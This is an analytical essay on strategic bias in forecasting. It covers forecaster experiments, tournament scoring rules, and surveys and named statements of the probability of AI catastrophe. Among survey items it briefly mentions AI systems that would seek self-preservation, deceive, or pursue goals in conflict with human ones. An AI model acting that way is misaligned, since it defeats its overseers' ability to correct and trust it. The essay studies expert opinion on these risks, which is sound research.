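*Frictions in Forecasting* (Hack, Pavlova and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) describes a planned experiment on the financial market experts whom the German research institute ZEW surveys every month. It was to run in the survey of 3 to 10 November 2025, with an expected 120 to 150 participants. Everyone would see their own previous forecast of German growth and the panel's average. A randomly chosen half would also learn what share of the panel had forecast lower growth than they had. Both groups would forecast growth and guess the consensus before and after seeing the information.

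Suppose a panelist forecast growth of 0.4 percent when the average was 0.2, and assumed that about 70 percent of her colleagues were below her. If she wants to stay with the crowd and learns that 95 percent were below her, she should cut her forecast. If she wants to stand out and learns that only 60 percent were, she should raise her forecast. An honest forecaster who already knows the average has less reason to react. She might still react a little, because 95 percent also suggests that her colleagues agree closely, and she may treat their agreement as evidence.

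Hack and colleagues do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. In a survey that closed in February 2026, *Determinants of Professional Forecasting*, they asked other researchers to predict the findings. With 60 to 75 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so a null result would not rule out modest strategic behaviour.

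The closest available result is from a survey experiment by Dräger, Gründler and Potrafke (2025), *Peer Effects in Macroeconomic Expectations*, which found sizable peer effects on the expectations of experts in 135 countries. This does not show strategic bias, because honest experts also learn from one another's forecasts.

### Hiding the crowd on Estimize

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied users of Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast company earnings. About a third of these users were finance professionals, and many of the rest were students or worked in information technology. Before making a forecast, users could open a page showing everyone else's. Those who looked made more accurate individual forecasts, but the average of their forecasts was usually less accurate than the average of forecasts by users who had not looked.

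Users may look at others' forecasts mainly when they know little themselves, so in 2015 Da and Huang worked with the site to hide those forecasts from randomly selected users for randomly selected stocks. These "blind" users could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that a user with full access made at about the same time.

The blind forecasts were individually less accurate, by about 0.2 cents a share, but their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 cases. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this, which seems far too low. If each average were equally likely to be more accurate, the blind average would have about a 2 percent chance of being more accurate in at least 62 cases. That is still reasonable but not overwhelming evidence for blind forecasting.

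An invented example shows how individual forecasts can become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. A company will earn $2.00 a share, and four users privately expect $1.80, $1.90, $2.10 and $2.20. They miss by 15 cents on average, but the average of their forecasts is exactly right. Suppose they first see a consensus of $2.10 and each moves halfway towards it. Their forecasts become $1.95, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.15, and they miss by only 7.5 cents on average. But the average of their forecasts is now $2.05, because each forecast includes half of the consensus's 10-cent error.

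Da and Huang call this herding, although all four users may sincerely have changed their minds. The experiment varied what people knew but not their rewards, so it is better evidence about how to run a survey than about strategic bias. The one hint of strategy was that, for some companies with few forecasters, people who could see the others' forecasts made more widely spread forecasts themselves, perhaps to stand apart.

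In a pilot with 13 stocks, blind users could revise their forecasts as soon as they had seen everyone else's. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. But the differences were mostly tiny, and the original average did worse by about 3 cents on Gilead, which offset nearly all its gains and left the two averages with almost the same mean absolute error across the 13 stocks.

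The results convinced Estimize to hide other people's forecasts from each user until that user had made their own. Its consensus had beaten Wall Street's 57 percent of the time before the experiment, and beat it 64 percent of the time for the same companies in the year after the change. Other things may have changed too, but this is a larger test than the pilot. The improvement was smaller and not clearly distinguishable from chance where more than 30 people had made forecasts.

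When forecasters have reputations to protect, telling them something about their colleagues' forecasts may be better than hiding everything. Lukyanov (2025), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, models experts who look less competent if they change their minds. Hearing that a colleague agrees can encourage such an expert to ignore new evidence. Under some conditions, the best policy is to tell experts about some agreements and no disagreements while they are revising. Under this policy, an expert who hears nothing has reason to doubt her first forecast and becomes willing to follow the new evidence.

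### Why tournaments reward extreme probabilities

Forecasting tournaments often ask for the probability that something will happen and grade the answers with a scoring rule. A common one is

score = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule is proper, meaning that forecasters get the highest expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 80 percent expects a score of 0.84 if she says so, and about 0.82 if she says 95.

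That protection disappears if only the highest scorer wins a prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who believe an event has an 80 and a 90 percent chance of happening. If both are honest, the 80 percent forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she says 95 percent instead, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has an 80 percent chance. This lowers her expected score by 0.02 points but quadruples her chance of the prize. Her rival can then go higher, and so on until both say 100 percent and a coin toss decides the winner.

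In larger groups some forecasters go to the other extreme. Suppose ten people all believe an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and those who tie for first share the prize. They settle into a pattern where eight say 100 percent and two say zero, which gives each person an expected tenth of the prize. As in the growth forecasting contest for publicity, they look divided although they agree, and their average forecast is still 80 percent.

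Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, study the milder case in which forecasters care about their score as well as about winning. These forecasters still typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one. This can make a well-calibrated forecaster look overconfident, so probabilities that turn out to be too extreme may reflect strategy rather than honest error.

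Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results, thought this way. In an interview quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he said he modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes.

Payment dates can also distort forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study questions about when an event will happen, which organisers often score only after the event. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely next year or in ten years, and values a reward in ten years at half its worth next year. Under a proper scoring rule, she does best by stating a 67 percent chance that it happens next year. Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence of such adjustments in tournament data, and any tournament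 about the arrival of dangerous AI could have the same problem.

### Lotteries that make honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest in every situation if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and one question, each has this chance of winning:

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

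A forecaster can't affect the other scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting her true belief. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80 percent has a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she reports 80 percent and a 49.4 percent chance if she reports 95.

The lottery's weakness is that luck almost entirely decides who wins, and honesty raises her chance of the prize by only about one percentage point. With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches certainty as the number of questions grows. But this method guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change a forecaster's view of the others, which would rarely be true of ten questions about the same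 economy.

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no meaningful competition that has used this lottery or a related method that picks the winner partly at random. They propose a rule without randomness that scores each forecaster against the best combination of the other forecasters' predictions, calculated after the outcomes are known. If an event with a true probability of 5 percent happens, a forecaster who said 6 percent scores badly under the usual rule, but under theirs she might be compared with a combined prediction of 4 percent and score well.

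In tests on real forecasting data, this rule was better than the usual one at predicting who would do well on new questions. But Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium only for an idealised contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities. Their practical rule may even encourage herding, because a forecaster who knows something her rivals don't could score better by leaving it out of her forecast.

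### Students, small prizes and careers

The participants in the ball experiment were 21 years old on average, and reporters earned about €36 for a session of two and a half hours. With eight blue cores, misreporting was worth about four cents a round. An analyst with a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars at stake has far more reason to misreport, and someone who dislikes lying enough to forgo four cents might still lie for the bonus. But an analyst caught lying could also lose their career, while the students risked only a low rating.

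The reporters also could not build a lasting reputation, because they faced a randomly chosen evaluator and a new draw of the urn every round. But they got feedback after each of the 64 rounds, and an economist forecasting annual growth would need 64 years to get as much. Professionals may therefore understand their audiences less well than the students did, even though they have thought about them for longer.

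Estimize is closer to real forecasting, since its users predict actual profits and some do so for a living. But its prizes have been items such as an Apple Watch, and Da and Huang note that its users are free of the banking ties and career concerns that bias Wall Street forecasts. The ZEW panelists are professionals, but the experiment gives them information about their peers without changing what they earn.

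The direction of an experimental effect probably carries over to forecasters' careers better than its size does. The fall in honesty from 49 to 37 percent is a reason to expect that professionals also hold back surprising information when the public already feels sure of the answer, but it can't be used to estimate how many would.

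## What experts have said about the probability of AI catastrophe

Experts have given many probabilities that AI will cause human extinction, ranging from zero to 99.9 percent. Nobody can yet check these estimates, whereas an economist's growth forecast can be checked within a year or two. Some experts gave theirs under their own names in interviews and essays. Others took part in surveys, expert panels and forecasting tournaments that published only group results.

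The estimates vary partly because experts answer different questions. One expert could, without contradiction, see a 60 percent chance that AI causes a $100 billion loss by 2050, a 5 percent chance that it kills a tenth of humanity by then, and a 1 percent chance that it kills everyone. Any of these could appear in print as that expert's probability of "catastrophe". Estimates also depend on their conditions, since the chance of disaster if nobody regulates AI may be much higher than the overall chance.

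### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The usual baseline is an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people.

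| Outcome | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Answers to the first question varied widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives their mean as 16.2 percent and the range of the middle 90 percent as 0 to 70 percent. The mean is more than three times the median of 5 percent because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately report either the median or the mean.

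Wording also changed the answers. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have a lower probability than the first, but its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the first. The medians exaggerate the difference. Many people answer in round numbers, so a rise of only four points in the share giving at least 10 percent was just enough to double the median. The mean fell to 9 percent on the fourth question, perhaps because respondents also had to assign probabilities to good and neutral outcomes.

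About 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that respondents were offered money, and that hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the extinction questions. Among those who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5 percent. This is good evidence that strongly worried researchers did not produce the median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a small group giving very high numbers can raise considerably.

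Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the survey's questions and to its links with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers unused to probabilities may also write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, which asked researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Only about 3 percent named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can see a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misuse of existing systems.

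The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it said those results were coming soon. Kauk asked 241 language models the first question in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent with much less spread, but those models were probably trained on published expert polls, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Why AI researchers disagree

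For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

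The less worried experts also knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would improve the debate. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about these concepts, so we cannot conclude from the survey that learning them makes people worried.

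Only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and about 9 percent of the respondents, roughly ten people, were safety researchers. Most of those ten came from the fellowship programme where Field worked. The survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common each is. Even the less worried respondents mostly did not dismiss the subject, since 77 percent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought those risks were overstated.

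### Five-year risks in the Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Many of the participants are named as authors, but the study does not link ratings to names.

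The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. For 18 of them, their average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent if governments and companies took no further measures. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. For AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, it was about 17 percent, or 9 percent if governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

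These numbers are less alarming than they look beside the 5 percent from 2023, because they describe much smaller disasters. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. Readers cannot add up the 24 probabilities, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

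The panel was not a random sample either. Some participants nominated themselves or were recruited through colleagues, and each expert rated only risks in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such participants may be more worried than experts in general.

### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and members of the public. Its questions in May and June 2026 defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would cause one:

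| Progress in AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall probability depends on how likely they think each scenario is. An expert who shared these medians, thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6 percent. Two experts could therefore agree about how dangerous very capable AI would be and still state different probabilities because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

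The panel also forecast a lesser "harm event", in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 percent. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15 percent by that year. That is close to many of the Delphi figures, although the panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1 percent or less. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore probably comes from their different definitions of catastrophe.

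### Experts and superforecasters

People disagree even when they answer the same question, and definitions do not explain that disagreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to Grace and colleagues, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

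A later project recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Because participants were selected this way, the figures show how far apart informed people can be, but not how many hold each view.

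Here are the main group estimates with their definitions. All are medians except the Delphi figure, which is an average.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | 5% |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Institute's panel, AI experts, 2026 | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
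| Delphi study, 2025, dangerous capabilities | over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar | by 2030 | 21.5% |

Superforecasters' records are not enough to decide which group to believe. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

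Todd's scores concern what AI can do and how much money it makes, so a forecaster can be wrong about revenue and still be right that extinction is very unlikely. But the scores matter for estimates that depend on the speed of progress. Someone who gave too little weight to rapid progress, and who agrees with the panel that rapid progress is more dangerous, should raise their overall probability of catastrophe.

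### Statements under experts' own names

Statements by named people cover the whole range of probabilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects recent ones from current and former employees of AI companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote company leaders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Grey and Segerie (2025) list the probabilities given by twelve well-known people, including prominent sceptics, in *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

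| Speaker | Date | Probability | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | listed in 2025 | 99.9% | existential catastrophe, no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 2026 | about 50% | extinction, no period given |
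| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | 20% | a catastrophic outcome, no period given |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10 to 25% | something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | extinction within ten years |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | listed in 2025 | under 0.01% | not specified |
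| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | listed in 2025 | 0% | not specified |

The order of this table would probably change if everyone had answered the same question. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within a decade, while Amodei's includes lesser disasters and has no deadline, so Hubinger may be more worried than Amodei. Williams's figure, which comes from a news report, assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If he thought such action had a 50 percent chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall probability would be 40 percent.

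Other leaders have given warnings without numbers. Sam Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI. Elon Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation in 2017. Readers cannot convert such phrases into probabilities, because an expert who thought AI had a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that every other threat had a lower chance, could sincerely call AI the greatest threat.

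Experts' figures can also change as they are copied from one list to another. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's probability as 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at about 50 percent. Both draw on a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. A list with one number per person cannot show both figures, even though one person could honestly hold both. For example, his own reasoning might lead him to 50 percent, and he might then lower that figure because colleagues he respects disagree.

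### Why lists of famous people's numbers mislead

Ten of the twelve people on Grey and Segerie's list gave at least 10 percent, compared with 47 percent of the researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023. If we use the midpoint of each range, the list's median is 20 percent, four times the survey's. The people on the list are not typical researchers, so this difference does not mean that experts quadruple their numbers in public.

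People appear on such a list only if they are well known, are willing to state a number, and attract the compiler's attention. Suppose that 90 of 100 experts privately put the risk at 5 percent and the other ten put it at 50 percent. If five of the worried ten publish a number, but only three of the other 90 do, the published median will be 50 percent and the median for all 100 will be 5 percent, even if everyone who published was sincere. Selection could also work the other way, if worried experts kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

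In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) show how much answers can depend on an audience's interest in the subject. They surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was already in the 40 to 60 percent band beforehand. The question resembled the one from 2023, but it told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers. Before the talk, 93 percent also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 70 percent of American voters and 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in earlier polls.

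### Comparing public statements with surveys

Researchers have compared public statements with surveys before, but mostly on when human-level AI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' predictions were similar to non-experts'. AI Impacts later compared public predictions with surveys and found that the median public prediction was earlier, but by less than a decade. This gap may exist simply because people who expect AI soon are more likely to write about it.

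The same difference appears in newer forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the great majority of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Todd's scores are a reason not to assume that the panel was right and the leaders were exaggerating.

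The closest thing to a comparison of experts' public and anonymous estimates of AI risk is an informal comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an anonymised survey of people working on long-term AI risk. The commenter considered explanations that would make experts' public estimates lower than their anonymous ones, but thought the evidence did not fit them, because three earlier anonymised surveys had produced notably lower figures than this one. Since all four surveys were anonymous, the differences between them probably have more to do with who answered and what they were asked.

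No known data set pairs the probabilities of AI catastrophe that experts have stated publicly with those the same experts gave anonymously. As with economists' forecasts, the two probabilities in each pair would need to cover the same outcome and period and be given at about the same time. An expert who told a newspaper 20 percent in 2023 and an anonymous survey 10 percent in 2026 might simply have changed their mind.

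## Which distortions carry over to AI catastrophe probabilities

Economists' growth forecasts can be checked against results every year, but an expert's stated probability of AI catastrophe can be checked at most once, and people may not survive a catastrophe to judge the forecast. This difference matters because many of the rewards that distort economic forecasts depend on how an audience treats errors.

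Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about which expert was right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 1 percent, and a reader thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should still give the first expert a 48 percent chance of having been right. Had the first expert said 70 percent, that chance would fall to 23 percent, so experts risk much embarrassment only when they give a high probability over a short period.

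jzima's *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, has the same problem. The site's users put the chance at 1 percent, and the question closes in January 2100. Anyone who correctly predicts extinction will never collect the credit.

Slow feedback can also change people's sincere forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven predictions when they have to wait to learn how accurate they were. Extreme probabilities of catastrophe may therefore come from people who trust a theory too much rather than from people seeking a reward.

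### A penalty that only survivors can impose

An invented example shows what the missing test does to incentives. It is an illustration, not an estimate of how real experts behave. An expert believes that the probability of catastrophe is p and publishes q. Under an ordinary squared-error penalty, the expected penalty is

(1 − p) × q² + p × (1 − q)²

which is smallest when q equals p, so honesty pays. If nobody can impose a penalty after a catastrophe, the second term disappears. What remains is smallest at q = 0, so someone who believes 20 percent does best to say zero.

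With an added reward for attention equal to 0.32 times the stated probability, the best number to publish becomes 0.16 / (1 − p). The table compares this with the best number under the same reward if the ordinary penalty still applied.

| Belief | Ordinary penalty, with attention | Penalty only if humanity survives | Penalty only if humanity survives, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 0% | 16% |
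| 5% | 21% | 0% | 17% |
| 20% | 36% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 66% | 0% | 32% |

With the ordinary penalty, the reward for attention adds 16 points to everyone's number, and a reader who knows this can subtract them. Without that penalty, people who believe 5 and 20 percent publish numbers only three points apart, so a reader learns little from the published number. The reader could still work out the belief, but would need to know the reward almost exactly. A reader who took the reward to be 0.30 instead of 0.32 would think that someone who published 17 percent believed 11 percent, when that person believed 5.

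In this example, an expert who gained from reassuring people would publish zero. Two experts who both believe the probability is 5 percent could therefore publish different numbers, one 17 percent and the other zero.

Real experts face checks that the example leaves out. Colleagues can judge their arguments before the outcome is known, and some people dislike misreporting enough to give up money to avoid it, as in the ball experiment. Experts' stated probabilities may also be too rough for such fine calculation. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a description of them as a "gut feeling", and a sincere gut feeling can change from week to week.

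### Publicity without a winner

The motive to win a forecasting contest is much weaker for predictions about AI catastrophe, because a contest needs an outcome and an audience to admire the winner. A catastrophe would leave no audience to admire those who predicted it. People who predict survival will share the credit with nearly everyone, and if their forecast has no deadline, it can never be confirmed.

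According to the Rolodex hypothesis, journalists keep calling people known for one extreme view. This can happen whenever reporters want opposing voices, as many who cover AI risk do, even if no outcome ever shows who was right. If experts respond to this reward, their public probabilities should lie further from the middle than their private ones, with pessimists' too high and optimists' too low.

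A warning can attract a huge audience. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his resignation post accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million.

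The arguments were similar, and Lichtenberg mainly credits the timing, because Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime. An expert who raised their stated probability to get attention could not have counted on getting it. View counts also aren't evidence of anyone's motives, and resigning means giving up a salary, unlike stating a number in an interview.

It would be evidence of this bias if known pessimists gave broadcasters higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than they gave in an anonymous survey the same month, and known optimists gave broadcasters lower ones.

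### Careers without a track record

Brokerages were quicker to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for bold forecasts, while economists who founded their own firms grew bolder. In both cases, clients and employers could see the forecasters' track records. AI researchers can also lose their jobs, but nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so an employer has little basis for judging a researcher's stated probability except whether it sounds reasonable.

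Prendergast and Stole's model is the closest match to AI catastrophe forecasting, because it concerns one long-running question with no outcome. If it applies, well-known experts will revise their probabilities too little.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the 2022 persuasion tournament, with incentives to share the best arguments, moved neither the experts nor the superforecasters much. This looks like strategic reluctance to revise a forecast, but honest people with different models of the world could be just as hard to move. Some prominent experts have also revised their views publicly. Geoffrey Hinton said on leaving Google in 2023 that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner.

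Researchers could test for this bias by comparing experts who have published a probability with similar experts who never have. If concern for reputation makes experts reluctant to change their published estimates, those who have published should revise less after the same news. The models' predictions about age conflict too much to show whether young researchers should state higher or lower probabilities than older ones.

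### Fear of standing out

AI experts have several consensus views to stay near, rather than the single one that young stock analysts had. A researcher in a sceptical university department may have to defend a probability of 20 percent, while one at a safety organisation may have to defend 0.1 percent. Fear of standing out would move each researcher's stated probability towards those of their colleagues, so it could raise some numbers and lower others. But honest experts would also cluster by workplace, because people tend to join organisations they agree with.

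In politics, the pressure on stated probabilities used to be mostly downward. Lichtenberg argues that talking about extinction from AI was long unsafe for a political career, and that this had changed by September 2026, when Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". If fear had been holding down experts' public estimates, the estimates given under their names should have risen more after that month than anonymous ones did. Comparing the two would help separate this effect from that of new evidence about AI, which should move both.

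Climate science offers a possible precedent for understatement. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama", because scientific norms of restraint lead them to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. In 2001 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The panel's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of polar ice, which the panel could not model reliably. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres.

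Forecasts can prove too low for reasons other than strategy. A panel that leaves out what it can't model may be reporting honestly on what it can, and Brysse and colleagues accept that there may be several causes. They also acknowledge that the IPCC's first report projected too much warming. Their best evidence that published forecasts differed from what scientists believed comes from an interview with Jonathan Shanklin, one of the scientists who announced the Antarctic ozone hole. Shanklin thought that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been more pessimistic than the published ones. That comes close to describing strategic bias, but it is one scientist's impression of what others believed.

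The scientists had some reason to fear being called alarmist. In February 1992, NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of causing panic. A NASA spokesman said it would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable attack on scientists for being too calm.

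AI experts have less to fear from such a false alarm. NASA's warning proved false within months, whereas humanity's survival until 2030 would hardly count against someone who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction. They may still face ridicule for sounding alarmist. IPCC authors also had to agree on a text, while an expert talking to a reporter doesn't need anyone else's agreement. If the climate pattern carries over to AI, it should be stronger in joint reports than in individual statements.

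### Employers who can gain from alarm or reassurance

A bank usually gains from an optimistic forecast about a corporate client, so economists knew to look for optimistic bias. An AI company may gain from either alarm or reassurance, so the direction of any bias is harder to predict.

Critics think AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that while cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, AI companies flood the public debate with possible future dangers. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), says "unsubstantiated claims of power" draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers. Strict rules could also benefit large companies if smaller rivals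 can't afford to comply. Advocacy groups and safety researchers have an interest in alarm too, because donors are more willing to fund work on a disaster they think is likely.

Other interests give AI company staff a reason to state low probabilities. Customers, investors and regulators may avoid a company whose staff think its product could kill them. CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee who frightened off buyers would lose money, though one person's remark would rarely move the price much.

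Employment can also keep people quiet. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Someone bound by a confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish the evidence for a high probability, and may prefer not to state one.

The estimate of over 10 percent from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger shows how hard it is to infer a forecaster's interests from a number. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw it as either a public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing" weeks before the share sale. These readings assume opposite interests, but the number fits both. It is also consistent with Hubinger believing it, and influential people in AI had given similar odds for years. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said in a personal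 capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

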